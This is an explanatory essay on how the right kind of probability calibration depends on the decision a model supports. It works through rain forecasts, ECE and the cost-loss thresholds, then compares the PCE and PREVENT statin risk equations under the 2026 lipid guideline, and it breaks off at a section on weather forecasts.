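# Why the right kind of calibration depends on the decision a model supports

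## What calibration means and why there are several kinds

Calibration is agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen, over a specified collection of cases. For example, a rain forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. The forecaster can be a person, a simulation of the atmosphere or a machine-learning model, because the definition involves only the forecasts and the outcomes.

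Until well into the 1970s, research on judging probability forecasts appeared mainly in meteorology journals, often under the names "reliability" and "validity", and statisticians seem to have renamed the property when they took up the topic (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023, *On the Richness of Calibration*). The early forecasters were people who used a short scale, such as multiples of 10%, and their evaluators had only the forecasts and outcomes to work with. So the evaluators grouped days with the same forecast and counted how many had rain. Machine-learning researchers inherited this method, but cases can also be grouped in other ways, and much of the variety in today's definitions of calibration comes from using different groupings.

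### Calibration for a yes/no event

Write X for what the forecaster knows about a day, f(X) for the stated probability of rain, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The basic definition, as Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, give it, is then

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p, for every probability p that the forecaster uses.

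E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among the cases where". Because Y is either 1 or 0, its average is the share of rainy days.

Real forecasters miss this standard by some margin, and the usual ways to display and measure the margin are the reliability diagram and the expected calibration error (ECE). Take an invented forecaster with a record of 1,000 days, who uses ten different probabilities:

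| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 18 | 9% | 4 |
| 15% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 5 |
| 25% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 5 |
| 35% | 100 | 38 | 38% | 3 |
| 45% | 50 | 23 | 46% | 1 |
| 55% | 50 | 27 | 54% | 1 |
| 65% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 |
| 75% | 100 | 68 | 68% | 7 |
| 85% | 100 | 76 | 76% | 9 |
| 95% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 9 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency (vertical axis) against the forecast (horizontal axis). For a calibrated forecaster, every point lies on the diagonal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), which credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler in 1977, explains that points above the diagonal mean the forecasts were too low and points below it mean they were too high. Here the first five points lie above the line and the last five below it. The forecaster is overconfident because the low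 forecasts are too low and the high ones too high.

The ECE condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each row weighted by its number of days:

ECE = Σ (days in row ÷ all days) × |forecast − observed frequency|

For the table, this comes to (200 × 4 + 150 × 5 + … + 50 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. A machine-learning model can output any number between 0 and 1, so hardly any two cases share a forecast. Evaluators therefore group nearby forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency in that bin. *V-ECE* (2026) traces this binned version to papers by Naeini and colleagues in 2015 and Guo and colleagues in 2017. It remains the most popular measure despite known defects, one of which is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change its value a lot.

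### Calibration is not usefulness

It rained on 413 of the 1,000 days in the table. A second forecaster who knew only that figure and predicted a 41.3% chance of rain every day would have an ECE of zero. This beats the first forecaster's score, even though the second forecaster's predictions give no information about any particular day. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the same point more generally, noting that always predicting the average outcome is perfectly calibrated, and so is predicting the true probability of every case.

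Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree about tomorrow. One may put the chance of rain at 60% and the other at 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

The second forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well predictions separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. In the table, the average forecast was about 60% on rainy days and 29% on dry days. For the forecaster who always announces 41.3%, both averages are 41.3%. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, suggests drawing one curve for the forecasts issued before events and another for those issued before non-events, and seeing how little the two overlap.

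Judgments can also score well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people gave the probability that a cell was a blast cell (an immature blood cell), and half of the cells were. The study scores reliability, where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is the worst possible, separately from resolution, which measures how well the judgments separate blast cells from other cells and runs from 0 to 0.25. Answering 50% every time gives perfect reliability but a resolution of 0. A person who is completely certain and wrong about every cell gets the worst reliability but the full 0.25 for resolution, because their answers still separate the two groups perfectly, with the labels reversed.

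Sharpness, a related property that often causes confusion, is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. A forecast of 17 to 19 °C is sharper than one of 10 to 26 °C. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness depends only on the forecasts. One can therefore measure sharpness before any outcome is known, and a very sharp forecaster can be badly wrong. The forecasting literature usually recommends seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

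### From a probability to a decision

Suppose someone can protect against an event at cost C, and will suffer a loss L if the event comes and finds them unprotected. This is the cost-loss model, which Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces to work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1966 and 1977. It has four possible outcomes. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, an unprotected event costs L, and an unprotected quiet day costs nothing. If the probability of the event is p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

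pL > C, that is, when p > C/L.

A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L, which is the decision threshold. In an example from *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the threshold is 0.1. The model assumes that C is smaller than L and that protection removes the whole loss. Other cost structures also give a threshold. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it. These are equal at p = 0.1, so carrying the umbrella is the better choice when p is higher than that.

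The rule requires the true probability, but the user has only the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on a fraction p of the days with forecast p, then a user with no other information can do no better than to apply the threshold directly to the forecast. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibrated forecaster who says 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. A person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no other response to the two forecasts does better. More generally, forecasts of a yes/no outcome are calibrated exactly when no user, whatever their costs, could gain by consistently swapping one action for another.

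How much harm does imperfect calibration do? That depends on the threshold, as two users of the forecaster in the table would discover.

For the first user, protection costs 5 and an unprotected wet day costs 10, so the threshold is 50%. Following the forecasts, this user protects on 400 days at a cost of 2,000 and is unprotected on 139 wet days at a cost of 1,390, for a total of 3,390. With the forecaster who always announces 41.3%, the same user would never protect, at a cost of 4,130. The gaps in the table do this user no harm, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

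The second user pays 8 for protection and loses 100 on an unprotected wet day, so the threshold is 8% and this user goes unprotected on the 200 days with a 5% forecast. It rains on 18 of those days, for a loss of 1,800, while protection would have cost 1,600. The user's total cost is 8,200, compared with 8,000 under the constant forecast of 41.3%, which would have led the user to protect every day. The uninformative forecaster is better for this user because of a four-point error in a single row, where the forecast was 5% and it rained on 9% of days. The first forecaster's ECE is 0.05 for both users.

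### Three kinds of calibration for numerical outcomes

Forecasting rain or no rain is the simplest case, because a single probability describes the whole forecast. Many decisions depend instead on a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the length of an operation, or the size of a loss. The forecast is then a full probability distribution, and "the probabilities match what happens" can mean several things. F_x denotes the distribution the model predicts for input x. Its τ-quantile, q_τ(x), is the value below which the outcome should fall with probability τ, so the 0.5-quantile is the median.

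**Distribution calibration.** Among cases with the same predicted distribution, outcomes follow that distribution:

P(Y ≤ y | F_X = F) = F(y), for every value y and every distribution F that the model issues.

Distribution calibration averages over cases with the same forecast. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Distribution Calibration for Regression* as the counterpart of the rain definition for numerical outcomes. It is the right condition for someone who wants to know what happens when the model issues a particular forecast.

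**Coverage calibration.** Stated quantiles are right at their stated rate over the whole population:

P(Y ≤ q_τ(X)) = τ, for every τ between 0 and 1.

Coverage calibration averages over all cases, whatever the forecast. When a model has it, the interval from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile contains the outcome 90% of the time. To check it, an analyst records the quantile level at which each outcome fell in its predicted distribution (the probability integral transform, or PIT) and plots a histogram of these values, which should be flat. This kind of calibration matters to someone who wants to know how often the model's intervals contain the outcome overall.

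**Individual calibration.** The predicted distribution is right for each input separately:

P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F_x(y), for every x and every y.

Individual calibration does not average over cases, so the only randomness left is in the outcome itself. A patient who asks whether the odds are right for them is asking about this kind of calibration. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) shows that, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the condition amounts to predicting the exact true distribution, which no finite set of data can verify without further assumptions.

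Individual calibration implies distribution calibration, and distribution calibration implies coverage calibration. The first implication holds because if F is the true distribution for every case where it is predicted, it is also the distribution of those cases' outcomes taken together. Song and colleagues proved the second implication. All cases with the same forecast have the same predicted τ-quantile, and under distribution calibration their outcomes fall below it with probability τ. Since this holds for every forecast, it holds on average over all of them.

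Neither implication holds in reverse. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution of temperatures every day is distribution-calibrated, but individually wrong about every day that differs from the average. A model can also have perfect coverage without being distribution-calibrated. Suppose it issues only two temperature forecasts, one cold and one mild, equally often, and the temperature falls below the stated τ-quantile with frequency τ² after the cold forecast and 2τ − τ² after the mild one. These frequencies average to τ at every level, so coverage is perfect. But the temperature falls below the stated median on only 25% of cold-forecast days and on 75% of mild-forecast days. The cold forecasts are too cold and the mild ones too warm, and the errors cancel in the overall count.

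Errors can cancel between groups of people as well as between forecasts. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can pass the overall check even if the outcome is always below the predicted median for men and always above it for women. Group calibration rules this out for a set of named groups by requiring the condition to hold within each one. Individual calibration implies group calibration, which implies coverage calibration if the groups together make up the population.

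### The current map and its confusing names

Researchers have defined dozens of further variants. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), the most recent systematic comparison, works out which definitions imply which for yes/no events, unordered classes, counts and continuous quantities. Distribution calibration, which the paper calls auto-calibration, implies all the others it considers. The paper leaves out conditions that refer to the input x, such as individual calibration. Stronger definitions are harder to check. The weakest are easy, but distribution calibration is "very difficult, if not impossible" to check for numerical outcomes, where a model may never issue the same distribution twice.

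Some definitions in the hierarchy become equivalent when there are fewer possible outcomes. For yes/no events, distribution calibration and the PIT version of coverage calibration coincide, provided that a random draw smooths out the jumps between the two outcomes. This is one reason the rain example can mislead, since the choice of definition matters least for yes/no events. The differences are already plain with three classes. Resin and colleagues describe a forecast that gives 40% to one class and 30% to each of the others, when the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The stated confidence in the favoured class is correct, so the forecast passes a popular test called confidence calibration, even though another class is more common.

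Derr and colleagues sort the definitions by purpose. One type requires a summary of the forecast, such as its median or its most likely class, to be correct for the cases that received it. Another, decision calibration, requires the losses that users expect from the forecasts to equal the losses they incur. Perfect distribution calibration implies both, but the guarantee can fail when distribution calibration is only approximate. For example, with two classes, a model that is off by two points may give 51% to a class whose true frequency is 49%, and so name the wrong class as more likely.

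Their example is a system in Wisconsin's public schools that uses eighth-grade data to predict each student's chance of graduating on time, and sorts students by that prediction into high, medium or low risk of dropping out. The system fails the basic definition of calibration because, among students with prediction p, the graduation rate is not p. Average predictions and graduation rates also differ within each risk category. But the high-risk students did graduate least often, so the categories are sound. A school that wants to know whom to help first can use these predictions, but an official who needs to budget for the number of dropouts cannot. Derr and colleagues conclude that no definition of calibration seems to be the "right" one, and that the choice depends on the context.

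The names make that choice harder. *Parity Calibration* (2023) reports that coverage calibration is also called probabilistic, quantile or average calibration, or just "calibration", and *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) adds "marginal". But Resin and colleagues use "marginal calibration" to mean that the predicted distributions, averaged over all cases, match the overall distribution of outcomes. They also use "quantile calibration" for something stronger than what Song and colleagues mean by it. "Distribution calibration" is also ambiguous. *Survey Statistics*, a blog post that lists five meanings of "calibration", applies the term to what Zhao and colleagues call individual calibration. The formula is a better guide than the name, and the part to read first is what follows the vertical bar, which can be the forecast, the input, or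 nothing.

Nobody can verify individual calibration from data alone, and most tests can't check distribution calibration once the outcome is more than a yes or no. Someone who deploys a model therefore has to choose a weaker condition, and Simeone offers a reason to think that the decision can guide this choice. He proves that a person who wants the best average result needs the full distribution of outcomes, whereas one who wants the best result they can secure with, say, 95% probability can do just as well with a well-chosen set of outcomes that contains the true one 95% of the time. People with different aims therefore need different information, and different guarantees about it. The general claim to test against particular cases is that the kind of calibration to require of a model follows from the decision it supports, meaning the actions available, how bad each would be under each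 outcome, and whose cases the guarantee has to cover.

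## Statin prescribing: calibration near a treatment threshold

Statins lower LDL cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. People who have already had a heart attack have a strong reason to take one. The decision is harder for healthy people, most of whom would go ten years without a heart attack or stroke even without the drug. Under US guidelines, doctors therefore start from a forecast of the probability that the patient will have a stroke, a heart attack or a fatal coronary event (an "event" below) within ten years. From 2013 until 2026, the guidelines recommended a statin once this forecast reached 7.5%.

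The decision looks much like the cost-loss model because it involves one treatment, one kind of event and one published cutoff. But unlike the umbrella in the earlier example, which has no effect on the rain, a statin can prevent the heart attack. "The probability of an event" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether the patient will be taking a statin during those ten years.

### The old equations and their replacement

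The forecast used to come from the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which use a patient's age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. Their developers had data on about 25,000 people. Some were born before 1930, and their lifetime exposure to risk factors differed from that of today's patients. The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris et al., 2026) reports that the PCE overestimated risk in many individuals.

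That guideline, published in March 2026 by the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other societies, replaced the PCE with the PREVENT equations. The Heart Association's researchers had fitted PREVENT to about 3.3 million US adults and tested it on another 3.3 million. PREVENT drops race, adds kidney function, covers ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 79, and can forecast risk over 30 years as well as ten. For the same patient, its ten-year forecast is typically 40% to 50% lower than the PCE's.

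Keeping the old cutoffs would have taken millions of people out of the treatment range, so the guideline lowered them too. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise what doctors should now do in each band:

| Category | Old range (PCE) | New range (PREVENT) | Advice since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | under 3% | Lifestyle advice; a statin is reasonable for some people under 60 |
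| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussion with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

Blumenthal and colleagues give three reasons for the new numbers. One compares benefit with harm. In trials, a moderate-intensity statin cuts the risk of an event by about 35%, so if 3% of untreated people would have an event, treating 100 of them prevents about one (3 × 0.35 = 1.05). Statins also bring on diabetes in some people who are already close to it, and at a 3% event rate they cause one extra case for each event they prevent. Above 3%, they are expected to prevent more events than they cause cases of diabetes. For high-intensity statins, which cut risk by about 45% but cause more diabetes, the two counts are equal at an event rate of about 7%. The panel concedes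 that a case of diabetes and a heart attack are not equally serious, so benefit and harm may not balance at 3%.

The 2013 panel had similar trial evidence but set the risk threshold for considering a statin at 5%, leaving a margin in case the PCE overestimated risk. The 2026 panel trusted PREVENT enough to use 3% without such a margin.

The second reason is that the new bands pick out roughly the same groups as the old ones. The third is that about the same number of people are identified for at least a discussion of statins. Of 70 million adults aged 40 to 75 whose treatment depends on the forecast, a PCE cutoff of 5% identifies 26 million, and a PREVENT cutoff of 3% identifies 25 million.

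### Equal discrimination, unequal calibration

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) is the largest independent comparison with a full ten years of follow-up. It covers 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system that holds its members' pharmacy and hospital records. In 2013 these members were aged 40 to 75 and had no cardiovascular disease, no diabetes and no statin prescription in the previous two years. The researchers computed both forecasts from the 2013 records and counted 6,528 events (3.4% of patients) through the end of 2023.

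The two sets of equations discriminated almost equally well, so discrimination alone gives no reason to prefer either. The C statistic, the chance that a patient who had an event received a higher forecast than a patient who did not, was 0.725 for the PCE and 0.723 for PREVENT (guessing gives 0.5).

To assess calibration, the table compares the average forecast for everyone in the band with the percentage of patients who had an event. It gives that percentage for the whole band, for patients who never filled a statin prescription during follow-up, and for patients who filled at least one.

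| Equations | Forecast band | Average forecast | Observed, all | Observed, no statin | Observed, statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| PCE | 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| PCE | 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| PREVENT | 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| PREVENT | 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| PREVENT | 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

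In the cohort as a whole, PREVENT's forecasts were within a percentage point of the observed event rate in every band, while the PCE's were roughly twice the observed rate. Patients with PCE forecasts just below the old 7.5% cutoff had events at a rate of 3.6%, and those just above it at 4.5%. Doctors who followed the rule in this population were therefore recommending statins from an actual risk of about 4%.

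Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two British risk models on 2 million patients. The Framingham model discriminated slightly better than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated risk. At a treatment cutoff of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

### Risk with treatment or without it

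The fifth column of the table reverses the earlier result and favors the PCE. In the lowest band shown, both sets of equations predicted an average risk of 6.1% for patients who took no statin. The PCE was almost right, since 6.2% of the patients it placed in that band had an event. PREVENT was too low, since 8.2% of its patients did. (The study's event counts imply a rate nearer 9% for PREVENT, which would widen the gap.) Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCE better estimates a patient's risk if they never start a statin, and that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone may undertreat.

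Two definitions of calibration are at work here. Write S for the forecast and Y for what happens to the patient in the ordinary course of care, which may include a statin started in year three. Write Y⁰ for what would happen if the same patient took no statin for ten years. Calibration to risk as patients are now treated means

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p,

and calibration to untreated risk means

P(Y⁰ = 1 | S = p) = p.

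A model can meet either condition and fail the other. Almost half of the Kaiser patients filled a statin prescription at some point, so if statins work, a model that correctly predicts their event rate must underestimate their untreated risk. PREVENT's input for statin use records only whether the patient is taking one at the start, and many people in the developers' data who were not taking one at the start began later.

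A hospital system planning how many cardiac beds it will need should use a forecast of risk under existing treatment, because it will face the events that occur despite that treatment. The statin decision needs a forecast of the patient's risk without the drug, because the drug's benefit is proportional to that risk. A 35% reduction from an untreated risk of 5.2% prevents one event for every 55 people treated, and from 8.2% it prevents one for every 35. The guideline's 3% cutoff also assumes a forecast of untreated risk, because it is based on event rates in people who were not taking a statin.

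Lee and colleagues are therefore right about which risk matters, but their comparison is not a fair estimate of it. Patients and doctors chose who took a statin, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably differed in ways the equations do not capture. Their definition of a statin user is also a problem, because filling one prescription at any time before an event, death or the end of follow-up was enough to qualify. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year, before ever filling a prescription, went into the no-statin group, while someone who stayed well until the eighth year and then filled one counted as a user for the whole decade.

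This sorting can produce a large difference even if the drug does nothing. Imagine 2,000 identical people with a 5% ten-year risk, of whom half plan to start a useless pill after five years. They will have 100 events, spread evenly over time and between the two halves. Of the 50 events among the planners, 25 happen before the pill is due, and those 25 people end up in the no-pill group. That group now has 75 events among 1,025 people, or 7.3%, and the pill group has 25 among 975, or 2.6%, so the pill appears to cut risk by almost two-thirds.

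The Kaiser figures show signs of this. In PREVENT's 5% to 7.5% risk band, statin users had 54% fewer events than non-users (3.8% against 8.2%), and in the PCE's bands they had up to 64% fewer. In trials, people assigned to take a statin throughout had 35% to 45% fewer events, and only 11% of the Kaiser users had enough supply to cover more than 80% of the follow-up. Statins alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

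The trial results also allow a rough estimate of untreated risk. The event counts imply that about 74% of patients in PREVENT's 5% to 7.5% band filled a statin prescription. If all of them had taken a moderate-intensity statin for the full ten years, the observed rate of 5.2% would imply an untreated rate of 5.2 ÷ (1 − 0.74 × 0.35), or 7.0%. Since most took it for less time, the untreated rate was probably between 5.2% and 7.0%, and PREVENT's forecast of 6.1% is in the middle of that range. The same calculation for the PCE's 5% to 7.5% band, where about 65% filled a prescription, gives 3.6% to 4.7%, well below the forecast of 6.2%. If all the patients who filled prescriptions had taken a high-intensity statin throughout, the upper limits would be 7.8% for PREVENT's band and 5.1% for the PCE's. These figures ignore other preventive treatment, which could raise them further, but they suggest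 that PREVENT may understate untreated risk by much less than the no-statin column implies and that the PCE still overstates it.

Forecasts of untreated risk are harder to check than forecasts of risk under current care, which can be checked by counting events among patients with a given forecast. Checking forecasts of untreated risk requires either patients randomly assigned to go without the drug, as in a trial's placebo group, or a statistical model of who starts a statin and when, which relies on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm.

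### How much calibration the cutoff requires

Clinical statisticians have their own scale for how thoroughly a model is calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues set out four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- **Mean calibration.** The average forecast equals the overall event rate. In the Kaiser cohort the event rate was 3.4%, and the band averages imply an average forecast of about 3.8% for PREVENT and 6% for the PCE.
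- **Weak calibration.** The forecasts are also neither too spread out nor too bunched together, on average. Analysts check this by fitting a line, logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(S), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.
- **Moderate calibration.** This is the basic definition of calibration for a yes/no event: of the patients with a forecast of 10%, 10% have the event.
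- **Strong calibration.** The forecast is right for every combination of the inputs, such as 58-year-old women who smoke and have a given blood pressure and cholesterol level. It corresponds to individual calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic".

A good result at one level of calibration is little evidence of a good result at the next. For example, a model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 even though its calibration curve bends away from the diagonal, perhaps exactly at the treatment cutoff. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not to draw that curve with any precision. At Kaiser's event rate, reaching 200 events would require following about 5,900 people for ten years.

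They advise against a popular shortcut, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and produces a single P value for whether forecasts and outcomes agree. The P value doesn't show the size or direction of the error. In the Kaiser results, for example, both sets of equations failed the test in every group of patients, with P below 0.001. The test statistic for PREVENT was much larger, indicating a worse fit, in the whole cohort than among statin users. Yet the forecasts for the whole cohort were within a percentage point in every band, while forecasts above 5% among statin users were more than two points too high.

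Which level does a doctor with a cutoff need? The answer depends on what mistakes cost. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, and C the harm of treating someone who would not. By the threshold rule of the cost-loss model, with L equal to B + C, the cutoff R for untreated risk is the point where

R ÷ (1 − R) = C ÷ B.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a 7.5% cutoff implies that the benefit of treating a person who would have had an event is about 12 times the harm of treating one who would not. By the same formula, a 5% cutoff implies a ratio of 19, and a 3% cutoff implies a ratio of 32.

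Net benefit uses this ratio to score a treatment rule. Count the true positives (TP), who received treatment and would have had an event, and the false positives (FP), who received it and would not. Among n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × R/(1 − R).

The second term converts the harm of unnecessary treatment into the same units as the first, so a net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one patient per 100 who would otherwise have an event and treating nobody unnecessarily. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Mishra and colleagues divide net benefit by the event rate, so that a perfect rule scores 1, and call the result standardized net benefit.

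Two of the PCE's errors in the Kaiser cohort illustrate this. Assume for now that the observed rates are accurate and that the cutoff is 7.5%, where each false positive offsets 0.081 of a true positive.

In the 7.5% to 10% band, the average forecast was 8.7%, but the observed rate was 4.5%, which is below the 7.5% cutoff for treatment. Treating 1,000 of these patients yields 45 true positives and 955 false positives, for a score of 45 − 955 × 0.081, or about −32. Because the score is negative, these patients would be better off, as a group, without the drug.

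Among patients with forecasts of 10% or more, the average forecast was 16.8% and the observed rate was 8.0%. This error of almost 9 percentage points is twice as large as the previous one. But both numbers are above the 7.5% treatment threshold, so treatment is right on average, and treating 1,000 of these patients scores 80 − 920 × 0.081, or about +5. A correct forecast of 8.0% would have led to the same decision and the same score.

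The second mistake adds more to the expected calibration error per affected patient than the first does. It still matters to a patient who hears "17%" and worries, and to a doctor choosing between a moderate and a high dose, but it does not affect the decision to start a statin.

Mishra and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a score ranks patients correctly by risk, then among all the rescalings that keep that order, the one with the highest net benefit is calibrated at R, meaning that among patients with a forecast of R, a fraction R would have the event. Suppose patients are treated in order from the highest score downwards. Each additional patient with true risk p adds pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when p is above R and negative when it is below. Net benefit is therefore highest when treatment stops where true risk equals R, and a score calibrated at R puts the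 cutoff there. A decision with a single cutoff needs more than mean or weak calibration guarantees, but less than moderate calibration.

They propose two alternatives to the standard method of correcting an old model. The standard method fits a new intercept and slope to all patients equally, and it may leave an error at the cutoff in order to reduce errors elsewhere. One alternative gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the cutoff, and the other restricts the fit to corrections that do well on net benefit. Both gave higher estimated net benefit than the existing methods when applied to the PCE in part of the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a long-running US cohort. The weighted version in effect uses less of the data, so its estimates are less stable.

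All this depends on scoring the right outcome. Mishra and colleagues define a true positive by what would happen without treatment, and the choice of outcome can change which equations have the higher net benefit. At a 7.5% cutoff, the event counts for the whole Kaiser cohort give PREVENT a net benefit of about 26 per 10,000 patients and the PCE about −15, which is worse than treating no one. Among patients who never took a statin, the net benefit is about 54 for PREVENT and 72 for the PCE. This second comparison uses the right outcome but the wrong group of people, for the reasons given above. In the PCE's 7.5% to 10% band, the rough adjustment for statin use puts untreated risk at no more than 6.0%, or 6.7% with high-intensity statins. Both are below 7.5%, so the PCE's error probably does put this band on the wrong side of the cutoff.

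The argument for calibration at one point also assumes that everyone has the same R. Blumenthal and colleagues want the forecast to start a conversation about side effects, costs and the patient's preferences, and a patient who dislikes daily pills has a higher R than one who fears a stroke above all. The guideline also has cutoffs at 3%, 5% and 10%. A model for this use therefore needs to be calibrated from roughly 3% to 10%. A decision curve shows how the model performs across that range by plotting its net benefit against R, usually alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The line for treating everyone crosses zero where R equals the event rate, which is 3.4% in the Kaiser cohort, taking the observed events at face value. The model is worth using at values of R where its curve is above both lines.

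The Kaiser study is less useful at the lower end of this range because its bands follow the old cutoffs. The lowest band, under 5%, contains 73% of the patients and includes risks both above and below the new 3% cutoff. PREVENT's average forecast in that band was 2.3% and the observed rate was 2.0%, but averages over such a wide band could hide errors in either direction.

### How many people the change affects

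Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the national effects of the new equations and the new cutoff separately, using a health survey of 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79, who represent about 180 million. Replacing the PCE with PREVENT and keeping the cutoff at 7.5% would remove 10.4 million people from the group who take a statin or have a firm recommendation to take one. Lowering the cutoff to 5% would add back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

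The net figure combines a loss of 5.3 million people aged 40 to 75 with a smaller gain, mostly 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79, for whom the old guideline made no recommendation based on risk. PREVENT also changes the order in which patients rank by risk. If it only multiplied the PCE's estimates by a constant, some new cutoff would select exactly the same patients as before. When Diao and colleagues matched the old risk categories to the new ones, 78.2% of adults aged 40 to 75 without cardiovascular disease stayed in the same category, 13.5% moved down and 8.4% moved up.

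Switching from the PCE to PREVENT did not affect all groups equally. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, studied primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Of the 36,430 who were not taking a statin, 9,541 qualified for one under the PCE at a 7.5% cutoff, and only 2,079 under PREVENT at the same cutoff. With a PREVENT cutoff of 3%, 27.5% more patients qualified than under the PCE at 7.5%, but the number rose by 32.7% among White patients and fell by 4.7% among Black patients. How many people in a group cross a cutoff depends on how close their original forecasts were to it. Patients aged 70 to 75 had the largest drop in average forecast, from 18.8% to 8.1%, yet they lost proportionally fewer recommendations at the 7.5% cutoff than younger patients did, because many were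 still above it.

Doctors disagreed about whether to lower the cutoff. According to Wright and colleagues, one side held that fewer prescriptions were the proper result of correcting an overestimate, since statins have side effects and doctors must treat many people to prevent one event. The other side pointed to trials that found a net benefit at risks of 3% to 5%. Better calibration cannot settle this dispute, which is about B and C, but it can ensure that a cutoff chosen on those grounds applies to patients who actually have the corresponding risk.

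A much larger expansion comes from a separate part of the guideline, under which a statin is now reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL. When Diao and colleagues included these weaker recommendations, and those for people with a ten-year risk of 3% to 5%, the total was 20.8 million higher than under the equivalent old rules, mainly because of the 30-year criterion. The American College of Cardiology, in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, reports a similar result from a study by Ahmed Sayed, Eric Peterson and Ann Marie Navar, who estimated an increase of nearly 25 million among adults not yet on treatment. They found 16 million people aged 30 to 59 with a high 30-year risk and a low ten-year risk.

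The case for treating these people is that damage to the arteries builds up over decades, and a ten-year forecast mostly misses it. This part of the guideline has the least direct evidence. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has run trials of starting treatment in people whose age or modest risk factors keep their ten-year risk under 3%, because the follow-up would be impractically long. Lee and colleagues did not test the 30-year forecasts. A direct test would take 30 years, and many of the patients would start statins during it.

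## Weather forecasts: one probability for many unknown users

A guideline panel can look for a model that is calibrated near its treatment cutoffs. A weather service has no such cutoffs to work with, because the same rain forecast goes to a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a family choosing between an indoor and an outdoor party, a gardener deciding whether to run a sprinkler, and an airline that may have to cancel flights. Each has a different decision threshold, and the service doesn't know any of them. If the right kind of calibration always depended on the decision, the service would have no standard to aim for.

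If weather forecasts for a yes/no event are calibrated, all users can treat them as true probabilities, whatever their costs. This result has a short proof and is the best argument for a single general standard of calibration.

### Two guarantees and their proof

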